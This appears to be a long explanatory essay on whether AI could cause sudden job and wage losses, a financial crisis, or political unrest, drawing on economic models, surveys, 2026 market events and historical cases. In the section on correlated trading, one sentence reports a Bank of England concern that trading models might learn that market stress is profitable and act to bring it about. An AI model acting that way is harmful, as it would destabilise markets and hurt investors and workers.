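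## Could AI cause a sudden fall in jobs and wages?

How much unemployment AI causes will depend more on how quickly it eliminates jobs than on how many it eliminates. Economies lose and create jobs all the time, and most people who lose one find another. Unemployment rises when people lose jobs faster than other employers can hire them.

Economists capture this with two monthly rates. Let *s* be the share of employed people who lose their jobs in a month, and *f* the share of unemployed people who find one. If the unemployment rate is *u*, then *s*(1 − *u*) of the labour force becomes unemployed each month and *fu* goes back to work. Unemployment stops changing when those two flows are equal, which gives

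*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

For example, if *s* is 1.5% and *f* is 35%, unemployment settles at 4.1%. If *s* rises to 2%, it settles at 5.4%. If *f* also falls to 20%, it settles at 9.1%, and most of that rise happens within a year.

Suppose AI eliminates 10 million jobs in the United States, where about 164 million people have work. If this takes ten years, about 83,000 jobs disappear each month, which adds 0.05 percentage points to *s* and barely moves unemployment. If it takes one year, about 833,000 disappear each month, which raises *s* from 1.5% to 2%. The job-finding rate would probably fall too, because so many people with similar skills would be applying for the same vacancies at once, and the result could feel like a severe recession.

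The formula has two large gaps. People who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed, so the unemployment rate can stay low even as fewer people have jobs. The formula also doesn't account for pay.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as AI approaches the ability to do every task that people can. It divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, measured by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time. The tasks are complements, so a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of another.

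Automation pushes wages up by raising output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But it also pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, which makes labour less scarce. Wages rise while the first effect is stronger and fall once the second outweighs it.

The point at which labour stops being scarce depends on how much capital there is, meaning machines, buildings and computers. Labour stays scarce as long as *K*/*L* is greater than Φ/(1 − Φ), where *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour and Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. Beyond that point, some people have to do work that machines can also do, so a worker earns no more than the equivalent unit of capital. This happens when machines can do half of all tasks if there is as much capital as labour, or about 91% of tasks if there is ten times as much. Wages can fall steeply. In one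 of Korinek and Suh's examples, they rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before the share reaches 91%.

The long-run result depends on whether human work has a maximum complexity. If it does, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. If some harder tasks always remain, the result depends on whether investment in new capital, which makes labour scarce again, keeps up with automation. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages collapse if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by more than 18% a year, and grow fastest when it shrinks by about 9% a year.

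They simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Grow slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some always remain | Collapse early, then start growing again around year 9 |

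The "bout of automation" scenario best illustrates why speed matters. In it, human labour keeps its value in the long run, but wages still collapse for several years because automation outpaces investment, which would be hard on people with mortgages.

With the model's starting values, a collapse would leave wages about 64% below where they began, while the economy in the two AGI scenarios would eventually grow by 18% a year. The model has no poverty or unemployment, because a single representative household does all the work and owns all the capital, and wages fall until everyone has a job. In a real economy, many people own little capital and could become poor. Part of the shock would also probably appear as lost jobs, because minimum wages limit how far pay can fall and some workers would quit before accepting a third of their old salary.

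### Bottlenecks, new tasks and slow adoption

One objection is that AI will run into bottlenecks. This would help workers if the scarce thing is human work, such as checking what AI produces. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) traces this need for checking to how widely the abilities of current systems vary. People could also choose to reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges. Korinek and Suh found that enough of these jobs could keep wages growing even if machines could do everything.

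A shortage of land or minerals would hurt workers, because it limits how much useful capital anyone can build. When Korinek and Suh modelled such a resource with a 10% share of output, wages peaked after about 10 years even under business as usual, and by year 25 labour was no longer scarce. But they also found that automating research could raise wages along with the returns to everything else.

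Jobs also contain many tasks, and a machine has to do all of them to fully replace the worker. In the simplest case in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), machines that can do a share β of all tasks can fully take over a job with τ core tasks with probability β^τ. For a job with ten core tasks, this probability is 35% when machines can do 90% of all tasks and 90% when they can do 99%. This protects most such jobs for a long time, but then they disappear quickly. The calculation assumes that tasks are spread randomly across jobs. Real jobs tend to combine similar tasks, so the protection is probably weaker.

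Another objection is that technology has always created new work. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, decides on a goal, writes a request, reads the result and judges whether to try again. People did all of these things before AI existed. A machine that could do each of them could take the new job as soon as it appeared. This reply is good if AI can do everything people can, but much weaker if it can't.

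Slow adoption is the best reason to doubt a sudden collapse in jobs and wages in the next few years. In Korinek and Suh's model, firms can use a machine for a task as soon as it is able to do it, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect delays of decades where mistakes have serious consequences. A delay spreads the same job losses over more years and gives investment time to catch up. It protects workers less if firms hold back for years and then all automate during the same recession.

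### What economists and AI experts forecast

In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, published in March 2026, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked five groups for numerical forecasts of these effects. The respondents were 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026, taking about eight hours on average. Each gave a forecast based on everything they expected to happen, then separate forecasts for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

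On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the slow scenario 45% and the rapid one 13%. The public gave the rapid scenario 18%.

The table shows each group's median forecasts for the United States, with forecasts for the rapid scenario in brackets. "AI experts" combines the company employees and the policy researchers. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, and was 62.6% in January 2025. The richest tenth of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023.

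| Outcome | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% (3.3%) | 2.5% (3.7%) | 2.5% (3.7%) | 2.4% (3.5%) |
| Annual GDP growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% (3.5%) | 3.0% (5.3%) | 2.5% (4.0%) | 2.8% (4.5%) |
| Participation, 2030 | 61.0% (59.3%) | 61.1% (60.0%) | 62.0% (59.0%) | 62.0% (60.6%) |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% (55.0%) | 60.0% (54.0%) | 58.2% (54.6%) | 60.0% (57.7%) |
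| Wealth of richest tenth, 2030 | 73.2% (75.0%) | 72.9% (75.0%) | 72.1% (74.4%) | 72.0% (75.0%) |
| Wealth of richest tenth, 2050 | 75.0% (80.0%) | 75.0% (80.0%) | 74.5% (75.0%) | 75.0% (80.0%) |

Summaries of the survey give different numbers for the rapid scenario, mostly because they mix groups and dates. The growth figure of "around 4%" in the paper's abstract is for experts in general by 2050, while the economists' figure is 3.5%. The paper gives the economists' forecast for participation in 2030 as 59.3% in the text and 59.1% in a chart.

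The median economist doesn't expect jobs or pay to collapse. Even in the rapid scenario, economists put unemployment at 6% in both 2030 and 2050, though AI experts said 8% for 2050. Economists expected workers' share of national output to fall from about 55% to 45% by 2050, but also expected median household income to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 after inflation. Wages can rise while workers' share falls if output grows faster than wages, as it does in the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026).

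Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would lead to about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050 than slow progress. They took the difference in labor force participation between the rapid scenario (55.0%) and the slow one (59.2%) and applied it to about 270 million adults. Spread evenly over 24 years, the loss is about 35,000 jobs a month, or 0.02% of current employment. Such a gradual loss would hardly affect the unemployment rate.

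But the survey was poorly suited to detecting a sudden fall, because it asked only about 2030 and 2050. If a bout of automation like Korinek and Suh's began in 2031, wages could collapse by about 2034 and be growing again by 2040, and forecasts for those two years would miss it. There was also a lot of uncertainty around the median forecasts. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found roughly a one-in-seven chance that participation would be below 45% in 2050. Most of the disagreement was about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about whether it would arrive. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, so the sample may be unrepresentative, although the researchers reweighted the economists by experience and continent.

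Respondents also judged six policies, each on its own. The effects below are the economists' median forecasts for 2030, in percentage points. A range means the forecast differed in the rapid scenario.

| Policy | Effect on growth | Effect on participation | Economists in favour | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining support of up to $25,000 a year for two years | +0.1 to +0.2 | +0.5 to +1 | 71.8% | 78.5% |
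| Unemployment benefits of 75% of salary for up to 18 months | 0 | 0 | 62.3% | 64.0% |
| Universal basic income of $1,000 a month | 0 | −2 | 37.4% | 47.9% |
| Federal AI programme costing 0.4% of GDP a year | +0.2 to +0.3 | 0 | 55.8% | 44.6% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 0 | 0 | 30.5% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 0 | +1 to +2 | 13.7% | 57.1% |

The economists clearly considered more than growth and participation. Of the policies, they expected the job guarantee to raise participation most, but they supported it least. Most favoured better unemployment benefits although they expected no effect on growth or participation, and some valued the benefits as a way to keep society stable. This makes sense if the worry is a sudden shock, because benefits replace lost pay while people look for work. Several economists doubted that any labour market policy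 could keep pace with rapid automation.

### Young workers and the remote-work explanation

American payroll records already show a fall in employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by how much of the work a language model could affect. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three groups.

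By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study gave 13% and 16%, but they used a different method that adjusted for changes at each firm, so those figures can't be compared directly with this one. Experienced workers show no similar gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%.

The gap comes from hiring. After 2022, young people in exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, but employers hired fewer of them. In the unemployment formula, this looks like a fall in *f* rather than a rise in *s*. The declines were largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work.

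This doesn't prove that AI is the cause. Junior hiring started falling in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released (*Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, in the newsletter Forked Lightning). New workers need supervision and learn by watching colleagues, and working from home makes both harder (The Irish Times, 2026).

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) tested this explanation with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When the paper estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately, a large increase in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When it estimated them together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from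 zero. The economist Joshua Mask also found that new workers in occupations suited to remote work earned less, but found no consistent harm from exposure to AI (Temple University, 2026).

Brynjolfsson and colleagues then added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to their analysis. This shrank the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations only from 18 points to 15, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut it to 9. Adjusting for education, remote work and interest rates together left a gap of 8 points, which could be due to chance. Education might explain the gap instead of AI, or AI might affect occupations with more graduates most because it is good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks.

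The evidence that entry-level hiring has weakened is strong, but how much AI contributed is still uncertain. The gap was still widening in mid-2026, which is some evidence that AI is a cause. Interest rates, which Google economists blamed according to Fortune (2026), had peaked long before then, and the shift to remote work began in 2020. But a Danish study that Karger and colleagues cite found similar declines among young workers, with no strong link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

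Recent graduates are finding it harder to get work, whatever the cause. Entry-level jobs made up 38.6% of postings in March 2026, down from 43.4% three years earlier, according to ZipRecruiter figures quoted by Temple University. The problem isn't limited to graduates, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

### The US job market in late 2026

The national figures show little hiring but no wave of job losses. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026), and revisions removed another 78,000 from the totals for September and October. Unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier and two points below the 6% that Lenthall-Cleary and colleagues predicted for this winter. Average hourly pay rose 3% over the year, before adjusting for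 inflation.

The unemployment rate is low partly because the labour force shrank by about 1.04 million people over the year. Participation fell to 61.8%, which is already half the drop that economists in the survey expected between January 2025 and 2030. Economists attribute the shrinking workforce to retirement and tighter immigration, though the monthly figures can't confirm this. If AI were making many people give up looking for work, the number who want a job but aren't counted in the labour force would probably be rising. IBTimes UK reports that this number fell by 547,000 in November, although one month is weak evidence.

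AI is also creating some jobs. Spending on data-centre construction reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). Construction firms added 95,000 jobs in the first ten months of 2026 and factories added 101,000, after both had cut jobs in 2025. Data centres were part of the reason for these gains, so some of the jobs could disappear if the building boom ends.

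Layoffs are historically low, but people who lose their jobs can struggle to find new ones. About 28% of the unemployed have been looking for at least 27 weeks, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026). If every unemployed person had the same chance of finding work, that chance would be about 19% a month. The true average is probably higher, because some people find work much more easily than others.

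Even so, as a rough calculation, an *f* of 19% and an unemployment rate of 4.0% imply that *s* is only about 0.8%. If AI then raised *s* by half a percentage point, unemployment would rise to 6.4%. In the earlier example, where people found work more easily, the same increase raised unemployment only from 4.1% to 5.4%. Weak hiring therefore leaves the United States more vulnerable to a sudden wave of layoffs than its unemployment rate suggests.

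## Could AI set off a financial crisis?

A financial crisis could also cause a sudden wave of layoffs, and AI could set one off in two ways. Companies might earn too little from AI to repay what they borrowed to build it, or AI might work so well that the people and firms it displaces can't repay their debts.

### If AI earns too little

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run data centres on a huge scale. After their first-quarter results, they planned capital spending of about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (December 2025) cites industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over the next five years. About half would have to come from outside the hyperscalers, mostly as debt.

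If investors want an 8% annual return on that $5 trillion, the equipment has to earn about $1.25 trillion a year after running costs if it lasts five years, or about $745 billion if it lasts ten. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, nearly 20% below its target, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*. That figure is uncertain, because Axios, citing unnamed sources, had reported nearly $70 billion in September. But OpenAI is only one customer, and some of the return will come from better advertising and search rather than from selling AI. The analyst Nicholas Mersch, quoted in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), argued that this boom differs from the dot-com era because companies are using the capacity they build.

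If revenue falls short, the AI developers' shareholders lose first. Shares in SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 14% in one day in late November, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). But a setback for one developer can benefit another's shareholders. Anthropic's shares reached a record on 4 December, as investors absorbed the news of OpenAI's missed targets, according to finanzen.at's *Aktien New York* (2026).

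The loss then passes to the companies that supply computing power. Oracle's shares fell 9.4% that day because of its exposure to OpenAI, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*. "Neoclouds", which borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out, have fewer other sources of income. CNA reported that the yield on bonds issued by CoreWeave, a neocloud, rose to almost 18% in late November. Yields rise when bond prices fall, so CoreWeave's bondholders had lost money on paper even though the company had not defaulted.

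Chipmakers lose orders when their customers cut spending, and they can also lose any money they have put into those customers. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. A lender then advances $20 billion for a data centre because the developer has promised to rent it. If the developer runs out of money, the chipmaker loses its investment and its next order, and the lender is left with a half-empty data centre and ageing chips. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, by Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) of the International Monetary Fund, describes the fund's review of 14 such circular deals. Since 2023, these deals have involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue.

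The remaining losses fall on lenders. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and that their total debts and other commitments exceed $4 trillion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The $4 trillion includes leases, purchase contracts and guarantees, so it measures what the companies might have to pay, not what lenders would lose (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). Pension funds and insurers also hold private credit (loans made by investment funds instead of banks), so some of the loss could reach people who have never bought technology shares.

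### Borrowed money and the November sell-off

Investors who buy shares with borrowed money can turn a moderate fall into a large one. Take a fund with $100 million of its own money that borrows $300 million and buys $400 million of shares. Its leverage, the ratio of its holdings to its own money, is 4. If prices drop 10%, the fund has $360 million of shares but only $60 million of its own money, so its leverage rises to 6. To bring it back to 4, the fund must sell $120 million of shares, a third of what it has left. A fund with leverage *L* must sell a fraction *x*(*L* − 1) of its original holdings to restore that leverage after a price fall of *x*. Those sales push prices down further and force other funds to sell.

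Hedge funds' positions in shares and the borrowing behind them have grown from 10% of advanced economies' GDP in 2024 to about 15%, according to IMF figures in Realtid's *IMF*. This borrowing can force funds to sell after losses, as happened to the hedge fund Situational Awareness in July 2026, when it lost money on concentrated AI positions and its lenders demanded more collateral.

A much wider fall came in the autumn. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by large technology companies, reached a record in early October. In November, the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections led investors to expect slower construction of data centres. UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). By 25 November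 the main index of chip shares was more than 43% below its June peak. The Nasdaq-100 briefly fell 20% below its record that day and ended the month about 17% below it, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026). A leadership crisis at the chipmaker Nvidia, new tariffs and inflation of 3.8% also pushed share prices down, so only part of the fall reflects doubts about AI's profits.

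### If AI succeeds too fast

The best-known version of the opposite trigger is an essay that Citrini and Shah (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published on 22 February. Citrini Research is an investment research firm, and Alap Shah works in investment too. They call the essay a scenario, not a prediction, and wrote it as a memo from June 2028 looking back on a crash. It has five main links:

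1. AI agents become good enough to do much office work. Firms dismiss staff and spend part of the savings on more AI.
2. Other companies lose their markets. Customers build their own software instead of subscribing, and shopping agents find ways round the fees that payment companies and other middlemen charge.
3. Dismissed professionals spend less or take worse-paid jobs, which pushes down wages there as well. Firms with falling sales cut costs by automating more, which starts the cycle again.
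4. Lenders discover that many of their loans depended on the same assumption. Loans to software companies relied on steady subscriptions, and mortgages relied on professional salaries.
5. Losses force lenders to cut back, while governments collect less tax and respond too slowly.

Baseline Crypto's *Is the global intelligence crisis a crypto opportunity* summarizes a scenario that ends with unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index down 38% from its 2026 peak.

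Share prices dipped in the week after publication. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market fall partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The essay's effect is hard to isolate, because new tools from Anthropic had already triggered a sell-off in software shares. Investing News Network reported that the Nasdaq Composite, a broader index, was in a correction by the end of March and back at record highs by May. The episode is good evidence that investors were nervous, but weak evidence about whether the scenario is likely.

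Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, quickly issued a rebuttal that blamed the alarm on ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Standard economics offers several objections to the scenario. Automation lowers costs, and if competition then lowers prices, everyone who still has an income can buy more. Replacing millions of workers would also take a lot of computing power. Rising demand would push up its price, and people would remain cheaper for some tasks.

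Mass unemployment doesn't always make lenders fail, either. American unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020, well above Citrini and Shah's figure, but no wave of mortgage defaults followed, because the government replaced much of the lost income and lenders let borrowers postpone payments. The scenario therefore depends on a weak policy response as well as powerful AI.

### Can spending collapse while output rises?

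The link between the third and fourth steps is the weakest. Citrini and Shah imagine "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary people. This is harder to bring about than it sounds, because total output equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports, and every dollar of sales becomes somebody's income. If a company replaces a $100,000 employee with $20,000 of AI and sells as much as before, the other $80,000 goes to its owners, its suppliers or, through lower prices, its customers.

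What matters is how much of it they spend. Suppose AI shifts income worth 5% of GDP from wages to profits. If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 40 cents, consumption falls by

5% × (0.9 − 0.4) = 2.5% of GDP

before any knock-on effects. That is close to the 2.6% fall in American output in 2009. Output can still rise if owners invest the extra profit in data centres, factories or anything else that people have to build. If they hold on to it, or use it to bid up existing shares and houses, firms sell less and cut production.

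So output can rise while consumer spending falls, but it can't keep rising for long if total spending collapses, because firms don't keep making things that nobody buys. The amount the economy is *able* to produce can still rise during a slump. The essay is more plausible if the machines add spare capacity while sales fall.

Britain's early industrial revolution is a historical example of the milder version. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Profits grew, and the people who received them invested much of the money, so the economy kept expanding even though most workers gained little.

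The speed of the shift matters too. Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected workers' share of output to fall by an average of roughly 0.4 percentage points a year under rapid AI progress. A five-point fall within two years would be about six times as fast. Investment would have less time to replace the lost spending, and households would have to make the same mortgage payments from smaller incomes. This is the most credible route from successful AI to a financial crisis, and it depends much more on debt than on ghost GDP.

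The two triggers would hurt different borrowers. If AI disappoints, data centres default on their loans. If it displaces office workers quickly, data centres may do very well while software companies and professional households default. Some private credit funds have lent to both data centres and software companies, so they could lose money in either case.

### Trading systems that act together

Either trigger would be more dangerous if trading systems all reacted to it in the same way. Markets normally absorb sales because somebody else wants to buy. Suppose each of *N* funds places orders that vary randomly with a standard deviation of σ, and any two funds' orders have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of their combined order is

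σ√(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ)

If the net orders of 100 funds each have a standard deviation of σ, their total has a standard deviation of 10σ when the funds trade independently, because most of the orders cancel out. If the correlation between each pair of funds is 0.5, the figure is about 71σ. The market then has to absorb imbalances about seven times as large, even though no single fund's orders have become more variable. Funds that use the same AI model, or different models trained on the same data, could raise the correlation without knowing it.

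The best-measured precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, which the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed in a joint report that September. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.

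High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They soon started selling too, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This raised the trading volume, which made the original program sell faster. Many other automated systems stopped trading when prices moved too far, which left fewer buyers to absorb the selling.

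At its low, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their values moments earlier. The exchange then paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The Dow regained most of the loss within half an hour.

These programs acted together because they responded to the same prices and volumes, even though they weren't copies of one another. None was an AI model in the current sense. The comparison is also limited because prices recovered quickly, the companies were worth as much at three o'clock as at two, and American exchanges have since added price bands that stop a share from trading far from its recent price. A trading pause gives buyers time to return, but it doesn't help repay a data centre's debts.

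Today's evidence of correlated trading is mostly about momentum, which means buying what has risen and selling what has fallen. In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England says correlated momentum positions could worsen a fall in AI shares. People can follow momentum without AI, so this doesn't show that AI models are already converging. The Bank's April 2025 paper on AI in finance raised the stranger possibility that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely.

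### How the official warnings changed

Financial authorities have become more worried within a year. According to Realtid, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then the IMF's chief economist, said in October 2025 that companies were paying for the AI boom mainly with equity, so a correction needn't spread through the financial system. That same month, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the G20 countries, published a report on monitoring AI in finance. Its main concerns included dependence on a few suppliers. By December, the Bank of England was comparing American share valuations with those of the dot-com bubble and expecting companies to fund much of the AI build-out with debt.

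The debt then arrived. Hyperscalers accounted for less than 1% of the world's investment-grade bond issuance in 2024 and 10% by October 2026, according to IMF figures in The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. (The Bank of England's figure for 2026 is about 8%.)

In August, Andrew Bailey warned in *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly correction. According to InfoCom's Greek summary of the letter, *Το FSB προειδοποιεί για χρηματοπιστωτικούς κινδύνους από τα frontier AI μοντέλα* (2026), he singled out the investments that AI companies and hyperscalers make in one another. But he considered AI-assisted cyberattacks the most immediate threat to financial stability. Bailey is also the governor of the Bank of England, so the two institutions' warnings aren't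 fully independent.

The IMF then warned against complacency in October, and its officials now said that an AI correction would affect the real economy. In November, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), its second of the year, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Both institutions described how a fall could spread, but neither predicted a crash. The Bank also reported that spillovers so far had been limited.

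### An ordinary bust or a systemic crisis

In an ordinary bust, investors lose money and the affected industry shrinks. In a systemic crisis, the losses damage the institutions that lend and make payments, so sound businesses far from the original problem can't get credit. The size of the initial loss doesn't reliably predict which will happen. In April 2008 the IMF estimated losses on American home loans and related securities at about $565 billion, and the worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed. In a single week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, according to Morningstar, but banks kept lending. Shareholders can absorb a loss without defaulting on anyone. The holders of mortgage securities in 2008 had borrowed heavily, often for days at a time, and their lenders stopped renewing the loans.

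The IMF similarly says that an AI sell-off doesn't necessarily threaten stability by itself, but could become systemic if existing weaknesses amplify it (quoted in MyJoyOnline's *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*). Four signs would show that this amplification was happening.

- **Forced sales spread to unrelated assets.** On 4 December investors sold technology shares and bought US government bonds, which is how an ordinary bust looks. It would be much more alarming if funds had to sell government bonds to cover their losses on shares.
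- **Sound companies can't borrow.** CoreWeave's 18% yield shows stress at one indebted firm. If profitable manufacturers faced similar rates, the problem would have left the AI industry.
- **Lenders face demands for cash that they don't have.** Direct-lending funds have promised to provide money on request, and Vamvakidis and Wu warn that many borrowers could draw on those promises at once.
- **Banks run short of capital.** In the IMF's latest stress test, banks with 22% of global banking assets ended up below regulatory limits, compared with 18% a year earlier. The test combined an AI slowdown with trouble in bond markets, and most banks came through it.

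By early December 2026 the sell-off looked like an ordinary bust. The economist Joseph Brusuelas told NDTV Profit that the bubble was "deflating" rather than bursting. But outsiders can't easily check how much strain lenders could take, because many of the hyperscalers' commitments are in separate companies, off their own balance sheets. Governments also owe more and pay higher interest than they did a few years ago, which makes them less able to fund a rescue. The Bank of England expects that in a more severe shock, losses on shares could lead global investors to sell government bonds as well, which would raise borrowing costs for governments that might have to step in.

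## Could AI destabilise politics within and between countries?

Governments that support lenders or the unemployed need the public to accept it. Workers who lost their livelihoods to machines have sometimes rioted, and in recent decades they seem to have turned to politicians who promised a break with the past. AI could also unsettle relations between states, especially if one government expects another to gain a lasting advantage. History and experiments provide decent evidence about the domestic risks, but the argument that AI could lead to war is mostly theoretical.

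### The threshing machine riots of 1830

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent started a wave of attacks on threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. The unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. People called these the Swing riots, after "Captain Swing", the invented name the labourers signed on their threatening letters. The army eventually put them down, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

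The labourers had an obvious reason to resent the machines, because threshing by hand had provided up to half their winter income and a horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive. But the weather was also bad in 1830, the harvest was poor, and news arrived of revolutions in France and Belgium, so anger with other causes could have led them to attack the machines.

*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper adverts and farming surveys to locate threshing machines across 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

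That gap doesn't establish the machines' effect, because farmers may have avoided buying them where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were only profitable for wheat, which English farmers planted less often on heavy clay, so parishes with a lot of clay had fewer machines. Clay had no detectable link with unrest before 1830, but clay parishes had noticeably less unrest during the Swing riots. The two economists estimated from this pattern that each extra machine caused about 6.5 more riots between 1830 and 1832, when the average parish had 0.3.

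The estimate probably far overstates the effect of a single machine, because the records are patchy. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but adverts mention machines in only 36 of them. If the records missed eight in nine machines everywhere, each recorded machine represents about nine real ones, and the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine. The correction is crude, but the corrected effect is still large.

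Labourers' other ways of making a living seem to have mattered too. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, where people could leave for other work, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families used to graze animals. These comparisons don't use the soil method, so they are only suggestive. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were a bit like a wildfire, in that someone will always throw a match but the fire only spreads if the forest is already dry.

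The comparison with AI is strongest on who gains and who loses. Threshing machines produced the same grain with less labour, which raised landowners' profits and cut labourers' share of income. The riots suggest that a society can become violent without mass unemployment. In 1834, winter unemployment was 7.6% in places that had adopted the machines and 5.5% elsewhere.

The comparison is weaker on how quickly jobs disappear and how concentrated the losses are. Threshing employed the largest group of workers in most English counties, and the machines created no new skilled jobs. Caprettini and Voth note that more recent technologies have displaced smaller groups, such as telephone operators, more gradually. AI hasn't caused job losses on the scale of threshing machines either. The comparison would be stronger if AI displaced office workers quickly and they had no other jobs to move to. Even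 then, those workers could fight back peacefully by voting, which almost no farm labourer could do in 1830.

### Elections after robots and imports

In *Political Machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen tested whether automation changes votes. They compared American local labour markets by how heavily their industries had adopted robots, while allowing for trade, offshoring and other explanations. Support for Donald Trump in 2016 was significantly higher where exposure to robots was higher. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president, if exposure hadn't grown in the years just before the election.

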